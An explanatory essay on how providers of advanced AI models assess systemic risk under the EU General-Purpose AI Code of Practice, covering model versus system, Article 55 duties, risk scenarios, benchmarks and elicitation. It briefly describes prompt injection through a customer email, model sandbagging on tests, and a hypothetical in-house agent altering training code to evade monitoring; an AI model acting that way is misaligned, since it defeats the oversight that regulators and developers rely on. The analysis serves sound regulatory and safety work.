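# Model-level risk evaluation under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

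## The legal duty and the difference between a model and a system

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop AI models and offer them in the European Union. It accompanies the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and gives those companies a detailed way to meet duties that the Act states briefly. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers safety and security in a further chapter, which is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models. Those providers commit to assessing whether a model could cause large-scale harm, reducing the risk where it is too high, and reporting to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

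The duty applies to the model, but most people only use a model inside a product built around it, and the product can be safer or more dangerous than the model itself. Much of the difficulty in applying the chapter comes from this difference.

### Models and systems

A hypothetical company releases a model it has trained through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. It also releases the model in its own chat app and coding agent, which writes and runs software. An outside firm uses the API to build a customer-support agent.

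The company trained a set of weights, which are billions of numbers, stored in files, that determine how an input becomes an output. The weights alone are of no use to a user. The chat app adds standing instructions about how to respond, tools such as web search, filters that block some requests and answers, and a box to type in. The weights are roughly what the Act means by a model, and the app is an AI system.

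Article 3 of the AI Act defines both a general-purpose AI model and an AI system. The definitions are easiest to read in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as it now stands. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

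These definitions separate models from systems less clearly than the example does. Article 3 defines general-purpose AI models but not AI models in general, and a set of weights running on a server also infers outputs from inputs, as a system does. In practice, a model is a component that many products can share, and a system is one particular assembly that integrates it.

The distinction matters because the Act regulates models and systems on different principles. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk for systems, from banned practices to minimal risk, and ranks a system largely by what people use it for. A customer-support agent would ordinarily rank low. If the outside firm rebuilt it to sort job applications, it would be high-risk, even though the model's weights were unchanged. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the Act ranks models by capability.

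A company can be both a model provider and a downstream provider. Article 3(68) defines a "downstream provider" as anyone who builds an AI model into an AI system, including a firm that uses its own model. The company in the example is therefore the provider of the model and the downstream provider of the chat app and the coding agent. The outside firm is the downstream provider of the support agent only.

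The company also could not escape the duties on models by closing the API and offering only its app. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and makes that system available. An exception covers some purely internal uses, but not those of models with systemic risk, which under *Recital 97* of the Act "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

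### Which models carry the extra duties

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, the chapter's central term, by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line of firms that runs from the model's developer to the people who use the finished products. The definition is meant for cases such as a model that, in any product containing it, makes it much easier to attack hospitals' computer networks, rather than a chatbot that gives one shopper the wrong refund policy.

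Because capability is hard to measure, the Act uses training computation as a proxy. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, would pass the threshold in a little under twelve days.

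Training compute is a useful measure because a developer knows it before running any tests. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. But compute is a proxy for capability, so the Act allows for models being misclassified in either direction. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must adjust the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it out of date. Training compute doesn't indicate which products will use the model, and a model can cross the threshold before anyone has decided whether it will answer customers' emails or operate a company's servers.

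### What Article 55 requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties fall away for models under free and open-source licences, though not where the model presents systemic risk. Article 55(1), of which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* is a clean copy, then adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

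- They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously, and the provider must document it.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including the sources of those risks, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
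- They must track, document and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, so that, for instance, nobody steals the weights.

Two of these duties already extend beyond the model. Models are used inside systems, so a provider cannot assess the risks from a model's "use" by studying the weights alone. The duty to report incidents goes further, because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI *system* that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or certain other harms. If the outside firm's support agent caused such an event, the reporting duty would apply to the company that made the model, even though the malfunction occurred in another company's product.

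The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. They became enforceable a year later, when the AI Office gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2027 as the date for models already on the market before August 2025. The amendments to the Act that entered into force in July 2026 gave companies more time for high-risk systems but, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out, did not defer the duties on general-purpose models.

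### What the Code is worth in law

Article 55 is short and does not specify what a state-of-the-art evaluation involves or how much risk is too much. The Code exists to supply those details. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society groups. The safety and security chapter names nine of the experts: the working-group chairs Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, and six vice-chairs. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that on 1 August the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55.

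Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The law binds every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and signing changes only how the provider shows that it complies. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) had reported 26 on the first day of signatures. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

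Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and it is still not on the list of signatories. Neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. In the summer of 2026 Meta did accept a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*). Signing does not mean that a company has a model with systemic risk, because the chapters on transparency and copyright also apply to providers of much smaller models.

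Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on" codes of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Only European harmonised standards, which are technical norms that the EU's standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request, carry a "presumption of conformity": a provider who follows such a standard counts as compliant with the duties it covers until somebody shows otherwise. The Commission had requested no such standard for these duties by the time the Code came out. Commentary often credits the Code with this presumption or something equivalent, which is wrong, or at least much too strong. For example, the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that EU regulators "will assume" that providers who follow the Code meet the corresponding legal requirements.

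Samwald and colleagues make the same distinction in the chapter's objectives, writing that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission's page about the Code probably encourages the misunderstanding by saying that providers who sign "can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code", which a hurried reader will take for a guarantee. The two statements are consistent if "show" means offering evidence that the AI Office then weighs. The favourable opinion of August 2025 does not change this, because it assessed the Code as a tool and not any company's use of it.

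Even if the company in the example signs the Code, runs every type of evaluation in the chapter and files its paperwork on time, the AI Office could find that the tests were too weak to support the company's conclusion about the model. The European Commission says that signing gives a company a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes would. A company that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, and the quality of its evidence can also be challenged.

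### The assessment in outline

A full assessment under the chapter has four steps. The provider identifies the systemic risks that could stem from the model and writes scenarios for them. It analyses each risk, using information from outside the model, model evaluations, risk modelling, an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be, and monitoring after release. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The provider must complete this process before placing the model on the market and repeat it when circumstances change materially. It runs lighter tests at set points between full assessments and reports its work to the AI Office.

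### A duty on models that has to take in systems

The difficulty appears in the chapter's recital (b). Samwald and colleagues first confine the chapter to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". They then add that providers assessing and mitigating systemic risks should also consider the architecture of the surrounding system, any other software that might incorporate the model, and how much computing power it can use at inference time, when the finished model is working on a request. Providers should do this so far as these things are "reasonably foreseeable". The drafters include these factors because they influence the model's effects, for example by making safeguards more or less effective.

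The invented case shows why the drafters had good reason to include them. The coding agent's architecture lets the model run a program, read the error message and try again, so it can finish work it would get wrong in a single reply. The support agent connects the model to customer records and perhaps to a refund function. A malicious instruction hidden in a customer's email could then cause the agent to move money, whereas in a plain chat window the worst outcome might be a bad answer.

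Inference compute has a similar effect. If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 5% of attempts, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts are rarely independent, and the user needs a way to recognise the one that worked. Still, the 5% success rate is a poor guide to what a user with the time and money for many attempts can achieve with the model.

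The recital is better read as placing the duty on the model's provider and requiring that provider to consider, among other things, the systems in which the model will run. This reading resolves an apparent contradiction in the recital. The Act also supports it, since systemic risk is by definition able to spread across the value chain and Article 55(1) covers risks from use.

The text gives some support to a provider who prefers a narrower reading. The passage is a recital, not one of the chapter's commitments, its verb is "should", and a company under pressure to launch could interpret "reasonably foreseeable" very narrowly. But recital (i) of the same chapter calls for interpretation in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and an evaluation of bare weights that ignored every tool and every retry would serve that aim badly. The text also counts against the broadest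 reading, which would make the company answerable for every product that anyone builds on its API. The chapter explicitly excludes AI systems, recital (c) ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk, and the outside firm is the provider of its own system.

Between those extremes, the provider knows much more about some systems than others. It wrote the instructions for its chat app, chose the tools for its coding agent and can test both exactly as they will ship. It may know only that firms commonly build products like the support agent. It can foresee an agent with access to customer records without knowing which records this one can open, what instructions the firm gave it, or whether the firm put a filter in front of it. Recital (e) encourages providers to cooperate and share information with downstream firms, which would help, but the firm may sign up for the API months after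 the tests are over. The recitals don't specify how many such products a provider has to imagine in advance, or how closely its test set-up has to resemble them.

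## Deciding what to assess: versions, uses and risk scenarios

By launch day, the company in the example has several variants of the model on its servers, and people will use each of them differently. Before it can run a useful test, the company has to decide which variants to examine, how much work to put into each and what harms to look for.

### What counts as the model

In the chapter's glossary, Samwald and colleagues note that one model can have many versions, which may differ in their fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), the tools they can use, or their safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that "in aggregate" make up the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a provider cannot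 treat this list as complete.

The assessment should include a version without safeguards, even if the company never releases it, because testing it shows what someone could obtain from the model by bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights. It should also include widely used versions, because a modest flaw can do a lot of damage when millions of people encounter it.

The mention of tools matters most, because two deployments with identical weights are different versions if only one can run programs. The coding agent is therefore both a product built on the model and, for the assessment, a version of it. Measure 5.1 lists input and output filtering among the safety mitigations, so adding a filter also creates a different version of the model, even though the filter is separate software.

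It is less clear whether different system prompts make different versions of a model. A system prompt is the instructions and background information a model receives before a user's conversation begins. The glossary does not list it among the things that distinguish versions, but the list gives only examples. Elsewhere, the chapter requires the provider to include "the system prompt" in its Model Report, as part of explaining how it intends the model to operate. The singular is awkward because the company has one prompt for its chat app and another for its coding agent, and API customers write their own. The most workable reading is that the company reports the prompts it wrote and treats customers' prompts as an uncertainty about use, which Measure 7.3 already requires it to explain.

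### The versions and uses in the example

With some further invented details, the company's list might look like this:

| Version or use | What surrounds the weights | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version trained to follow instructions without refusing | No filters; only the company's testers have access | Shows the model's capabilities without safeguards |
| API version | Refusal training and an input filter; customers add instructions and tools | Many firms build on it |
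| Chat app | The company's system prompt, web search, filters on inputs and outputs | Millions of people use it |
| Coding agent | A command line, files, internet access and hours in which to retry | Tools and time extend what the model can do |
| Coding agent inside the company | The same tools, plus access to the company's training code | It can affect future models |
| Outside firm's support agent | The firm's instructions, customer records and a refund function | The company can foresee products like it |

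Read literally, the glossary makes the support agent in the last row a version "with access to different tools", along with every other product that a customer connects to something new. The company does not have to assess all of these thousands of versions, most of which it has never seen, because the words "in aggregate" limit the assessment to versions that contribute to a systemic risk. One support agent that can issue refunds probably does not contribute to such a risk, but ten thousand similar agents that all follow instructions in the same malicious email might. The company could study that possibility with one or two representative set-ups.

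### Use inside the company

If a company plans to place a model on the market, the assessment clearly covers internal use. The glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory or by others, which includes use as the in-house coding agent. The Model Report must also describe how the company has used the model, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

It is less clear whether the Act applies if the company never releases the model. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out arguments on both sides. The Act applies when a provider places a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A business that uses a model in its own work arguably fits that description, and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use for "internal processes" among their examples of placing a model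 on the market. However, Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release. Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover internal deployment unless the research exemption applies. Recital 97 also favours coverage, but a recital cannot override an exemption in the Act's articles. A company that uses an unreleased model to build the next one could argue that this is research.

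The question already matters in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company in the example can avoid the legal dispute because its staff use the same weights that it sells. It should still list the in-house agent separately, because an agent that can edit training code creates risks that no customer's copy does.

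### How much assessment each version needs

The chapter provides for two levels of effort. Throughout a model's life, the provider runs lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its Safety and Security Framework, the standing document on its risk procedures. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. The company might run an automated hacking test whenever training compute doubles, and again on the day it first gives the coding agent internet access. Internet access changes the system around the model without changing the weights, so a trigger based on training would miss it.

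Lighter-touch tests need not meet the standards of rigour in Appendix 3 of the chapter. If their results are worrying, the provider must broaden or deepen the assessment, or run the full four-step process. The provider must also run a new full process after material changes, such as new tools or new integrations into AI systems. It may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

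A provider can also save work on a model that resembles one it already understands. Appendix 2 calls this a "similarly safe or safer model", and the status applies to one risk at a time, so the company might claim it for biological weapons but not for hacking. The comparison is with a "safe reference model". This is a model that has either been through the full process or was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

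- After identifying the risks, the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario for the new model.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant light-weight benchmarks that are at least state of the art. The provider may disregard small capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

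The provider still assesses a model that qualifies. The main benefit is that the provider does not have to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk, or give such evaluators free access after release.

Light benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting risks from new integrations. A company might update its model, find that the new version scores the same as the old one on a set of hacking questions, and at the same time let the coding agent work unattended overnight with internet access. The questions don't require the internet, so the scores wouldn't reflect the added risk. Only the conditions about scenarios and known differences could then reveal the problem, and both depend on the company's foresight, because it won't know of differences it hasn't looked for.

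The chapter contains two partial remedies. It compares individual versions, so the company cannot obscure the new agent's risks by grouping it with safer versions. It also requires providers to run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which refers to Appendix 3, where the test set-up must match the tools the model will have in use. On that reading, the company would have to test the agent with internet access. But a test that lets an agent work all night is not light-weight, and a provider that wants the exemption has a reason to prefer the question set. A benchmark run before release also cannot include the refund function that the outside firm adds three months later.

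### When a cheap test is enough

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss in general terms how much testing a regulator may demand. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. They start from the EU legal principle of proportionality, which requires measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced, and restate it in terms that apply to tests.

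On their account, a test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, be relevant to the specific risk and follow sound measurement practice. It should also be able to show progress, so it can't be a test that every model passes or every model fails. A test is necessary if no other test provides at least as much information with less burden. The burden includes both the test's cost and its intrusion into the provider's business. A test is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the information it provides, given how risky the model seems and how large the provider is.

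Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more resource-intensive ones if the results are inconclusive or point to higher risk. They argue that a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed at the real one, whereas success on a simplified task is only a weak sign of danger.

This works only if the simplified task is easier than the real one. A model may fail a multiple-choice question about a software flaw yet find the flaw when working as a coding agent, because the agent can run the program, watch it crash and try something else, while a model answering without tools gets no feedback. A simplified screening test for the agent should therefore give the model at least as much help as the product does, for example by pointing it to the faulty lines of code. Mougan and colleagues also concede that researchers do not yet have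 an accepted way to compare how informative two tests are, or to weigh information against burden. For now the decision is a matter of judgment, and a company and the AI Office could reasonably disagree about it.

### Finding the risks

Under Measure 2.1, the provider identifies risks in two ways. The first is an open-ended process in which the provider lists risks that could stem from the model, drawing on five broad types. These types are the areas of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk, such as public health and fundamental rights. Samwald and colleagues give examples including major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, environmental harm and the concentration of power. The provider then examines the nature and sources of each risk and keeps those that meet the Act's definition. It also considers whether a risk could materialise quickly, set off other risks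 or be hard to reverse, though a risk can qualify without any of these features.

The second track consists of four specified systemic risks that every signatory must assess, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes as a mandatory floor:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks come from enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making it significantly easier for malicious people to design, acquire or use such weapons.
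- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It may arise from misalignment, deception, self-replication or a model's autonomous work on other AI systems.
- Cyber offence covers enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

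For these four, the company can conclude that the risk is low, but it cannot leave the risk out.

Appendix 1.3 of the chapter then lists possible sources of systemic risk. A model in a laboratory could have most of the listed capabilities and propensities, such as long-horizon planning or a tendency to resist changes to its goals. Appendix 1.3.3 adds the model's circumstances, including its access to tools, computing power and physical systems, the level of human oversight, the release strategy, the balance between attackers and defenders, and interactions with other AI systems. It also includes the number of business users and end-users, expressly counting people who use an AI system that contains the model.

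That last entry brings the outside firm's product into the company's assessment. If the support agent becomes popular, its customers add to the model's reach even though none of them has an account with the company. The company can see API traffic rise but cannot see what the agent does, so it may know that this source of risk is growing before it can identify the risk.

### The place of fundamental rights

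Discrimination appears on the open-ended track but not among the four specified risks. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this a significant gap. They argue that large-scale discrimination or false information could threaten society as seriously as the specified risks do, and they doubt that providers will give much attention to risks covered only by the open-ended track.

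For example, a support agent might offer worse refunds to customers with foreign-sounding names. If hundreds of firms build on the same model, the bias could affect customers of all of them, and few of those customers could detect it. The model's provider has to consider this risk because the chapter includes non-discrimination among its examples. But it may decide that the risk is not systemic and assess it no further, which it could not do with cyber offence.

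According to Hacker and colleagues, the negotiators of the Code disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme risks or to give equal weight to harms such as violations of fundamental rights. Such harms may be more likely to occur now, but including them would have created more uncertainty for providers and made their costs harder to calculate. The negotiators compromised by putting all five types of risk on the open-ended track and keeping the mandatory list short. The drafters explain the list only briefly in the chapter, where Samwald and colleagues write that they based the four risks on the types, nature and sources of systemic risk and took "international approaches" into account.

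Predictable cost is a reason for a short list, but it doesn't show that the omitted risks are smaller. The Act's definition provides a better argument for omitting discrimination, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much older models also discriminate. Hacker and colleagues consider several readings of that requirement and reluctantly accept one under which a risk qualifies only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. If that is right, the company could exclude the refund bias by showing that its previous model was just as biased. Part of the gap therefore comes from the Act, and a longer list in the Code would not have closed that part.

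### A scenario for the coding agent

"Cyber offence" is too broad to test. Measure 2.2 therefore requires the provider to develop scenarios for each identified risk, with a scenario being a situation in which the risk might materialise. The measure is a single sentence with no template, and it leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to what is "appropriate". For the coding agent, the company might write the following:

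*Four criminals know how to run an extortion scheme but cannot find new software flaws themselves. They buy ordinary subscriptions to the coding agent and give it the source code of an open-source program that many European hospitals use to exchange patient records. They present the work as routine debugging and divide it among several accounts. Over five days, the agent finds a previously unknown flaw and writes a program that exploits it. The group uses the program to lock the records of forty hospitals in one weekend, and the hospitals cancel operations.*

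The actors are experienced criminals without expertise in finding flaws, so the company's testers should match their skill, time and budget during elicitation, the attempt to draw out the model's full capabilities. A scenario about a government's hackers would need stronger testers, but the model's effect might be smaller because those hackers can find flaws without help.

The group's access to the model determines which version to test. The group has ordinary subscriptions, so it faces the refusal training, the filters and whatever monitoring the company has across accounts. In a variant where someone steals the weights, none of these would remain, and the version without safeguards would be the right one to test. The agent has tools and five days, so the test environment should let the model compile and run code for long periods.

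The harm in the scenario determines what counts as success. A model that only describes a suspicious line of code has not produced that harm, since the most important part of it is a working exploit for an unknown flaw. The harm also connects the scenario to the definition of systemic risk, because finding new flaws in widely used software is a capability of advanced models, the damage is serious, and other groups could use the same agent in the same way.

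The other versions need their own scenarios. For the in-house agent, the company might describe a loss of control in which the agent alters training code so that the next model is harder to monitor. The criminals' scenario would be little help in testing for that, since no one in the loss-of-control scenario is trying to misuse anything.

### From scenario to test

Under Measure 3.3, the provider builds on its scenarios through risk modelling, which specifies in a structured way how the model could lead to harm. In the hospital scenario, the criminals must avoid detection by the company, obtain a working exploit, get into the hospitals' networks and lock the records before anyone stops them. If P(A) is the probability that they obtain the exploit and P(B | A) is the probability that every other step succeeds given that they do, the whole attack succeeds with probability P(A) × P(B | A).

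Suppose the group has a 2% chance of obtaining an exploit without the agent, and a 50% chance of completing the other steps once it has one. The attack then succeeds 1% of the time. If the agent raises the chance of obtaining an exploit to 40%, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. If the agent instead helps only with the other steps and raises the chance of completing them to 60%, the attack succeeds 1.2% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, but the calculation can help the company decide where to spend its testing budget, because it shows that measuring precisely how well the model writes ransom notes would hardly change the estimate.

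Figures for the steps that do not involve the model have to come from what Measure 3.1 calls model-independent information. The suggested methods for gathering it include literature reviews, incident databases, market analyses, forecasts and interviews with experts or members of the public. Hospital IT staff could tell the company how long they take to install security updates, and a market analysis could show whether criminals can already get the same help from another model. The provider must use this information when designing its evaluations, and the findings may also change the scenario. If incident records showed that criminals mostly exploit known flaws in out-of-date software, the company should also test how quickly its agent can turn a published security update into an attack.

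Mougan and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a malicious actor uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source code. They compare three existing evaluations, in which a model repeatedly attempts such tasks in a controlled environment. HonestCyberEval directs the model to code segments containing artificial flaws. It is cheap to run and works best as a screen. BountyBench reproduces the working conditions of security experts more closely and covers more stages of an attack, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval and move to the other two if there were signs of higher risk.

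The coding agent already has a command line and hours to work, so the company would struggle to justify stopping at the screening test unless the model clearly failed it. Even CyberGym would cover only the exploit, not whether the company notices a suspicious task split across several accounts or how well a hospital's defences hold up.

### What existing benchmarks cover

Writing a new test for every scenario is expensive, so providers have good reason to use public benchmarks where they can. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), proposes giving such benchmarks a larger role in deciding which models fall under the systemic-risk rules. Its "dual-trigger" proposal would classify models based on both their general capabilities and the harmful tendencies that safety benchmarks reveal.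 The study does not represent the Commission's position and relied on the third draft of the Code.

Vanschoren's main argument is that high capability and high risk are different things, so a model behind the frontier may still be dangerous. To limit costs, the proposal would first give every general-purpose model a cheap capability test and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded a capability threshold, showed a warning sign or were meant for high-risk fields would then get more demanding safety tests. This screening could miss some of the less capable but dangerous models that Vanschoren describes. A weaker model that is unusually likely to help with a biological weapon could fall below the capability threshold, pass both quick checks and never get the test designed to catch it. The proposal does recognise that risk depends on the product, since the intended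 field of use can trigger further tests even when a model's general scores are low.

It also depends on benchmarks that measure the right things. Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity benchmarks quite mature, but thinks those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists. They had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks into these categories. They checked its answers against those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions and found substantial agreement.

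More than 100,000 of the questions concerned hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact. Only 31 concerned offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 concerned CBRN capabilities. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or automate AI research. When Prandi and colleagues grouped the categories by specified risk, harmful manipulation appeared to have 88.2% coverage, against 1.7% for CBRN, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control.

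The 88.2% is misleading because it includes every question about hallucination and social bias. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a set of academic and professional exam questions, and the study counts a wrong answer on these as a hallucination. Only 642 questions, about one in 300, directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception. The low figures also need careful interpretation because the six benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and reasoning. The study left out coding benchmarks and SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark that its survey found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. The results are good evidence that the scores in a typical launch announcement provide little information about systemic risk, but they do not show that better tests are missing, since the three cyber evaluations above are counterexamples.

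*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) started from the risks instead. It selected 19 public benchmarks relevant to the four specified risks and tested 18 models on 1,188 of their items. It reworded each item in several ways and also placed it in a simulated deployment, with a system prompt, documents and an earlier conversation. Safety scores were 14 to 37 points lower when only a model's worst result on each item counted than when its results were averaged.

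Some fall was inevitable, since the lowest of several scores can never exceed their average. A human checker also judged that 17% of a sample of the altered items no longer tested the same harm. Still, a drop that large is a reason not to rely on average scores, especially for cyber offence, where criminals need only one wording that works. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage remains uneven across the four risks.

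Their simulated deployments are also generic. A language model generated the documents and conversations, and none of the simulations reproduces the coding agent's command line or the support agent's refund function. For the hospital scenario, the company would do better to start from an evaluation such as CyberGym and replace its tools, time limits and safeguards with those of its own agent.

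## Setting up the model as it will be used

After choosing an evaluation for the hospital scenario, the company has to decide how to run the model in it. The same weights can score very differently depending on the instructions, tools and time they get. Appendix 3.2 of the chapter sets minimum conditions for these choices. More than any other provision, it connects tests of a model with the products people will use.

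### What Appendix 3.2 requires

Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, so that testers can measure the full range "that can likely be attained". Under-elicitation is a failure to do this. For example, a tester might conclude that a model cannot write an exploit when it could with a working debugger or a second try.

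Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation. They must also minimise the risk of deception by the model, such as sandbagging, in which a model that recognises a test performs below its ability. To this end, the provider must at least:

- match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario, and
- match the model's expected use context, for example with equivalent scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and work through many steps) or equivalent access to tools.

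Both minimums apply to the hospital scenario. In the loss-of-control scenario for the in-house agent, nobody is misusing the model, so only the minimum for the use context applies.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required providers to elicit the "upper limit" of a model's current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities. It also required them to match the "realistic" abilities of misuse actors, but added that some of these actors might be unable to elicit a model fully. A provider could have used that remark to justify weaker tests where the likely misuse actors had little skill. The final chapter omits the remark and uses the words "at least" to make the actors' ability a minimum. If the company's staff know a technique that the four criminals don't, the general duty to minimise under-elicitation therefore still applies. The final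 chapter also drops the phrase "upper limit", although "full range" in the glossary preserves much of the idea.

The provider still chooses the actors when it writes the scenario, and choosing weaker actors lowers the floor. The chapter's security rules offer a check on that choice. They define non-state external threats as groups comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. If the provider has to protect its model's weights against such a group, it would struggle to explain why none of its hacking scenarios includes one.

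### Which products the tests must resemble

Under Appendix 3.2, any integration into AI systems that is "planned or considered" for the model informs the expected use context. Integrations already in use for similar models also inform it, if the provider knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model.

"Planned or considered" clearly covers the chat app and the coding agent. It also covers a feature the company is still discussing, such as letting the agent work unattended overnight. The appendix doesn't specify whose plans count. If a large customer has told the company it intends to connect the model to a hospital's scheduling system, the natural reading is that the customer's plan counts too.

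"Similar models" are those that the provider assumes, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. They can include other companies' models. If an outside developer has built a popular hacking tool on a rival's model, the provider should consider whether someone could do the same with its own. A model that is clearly more capable than any other may have no similar model under this definition, so its provider could argue that existing integrations are irrelevant. That argument would fit poorly with the chapter's instruction to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, since such a model most needs testing.

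"Known to the Signatory" refers to actual knowledge, and Appendix 3.2 does not require the provider to look for products it doesn't know about. But a provider that does the market research suggested in Measure 3.1 could hardly miss a category of products that thousands of firms use, even if it reasonably overlooked one customer's product.

The condition that the provider "cannot exclude" a similar use puts the burden on the provider, but there is no stated standard of proof. A ban in the terms of service would be weak grounds for excluding misuse, because criminals intend to break the terms anyway. Technical limits are better grounds if customers can't easily work around them.

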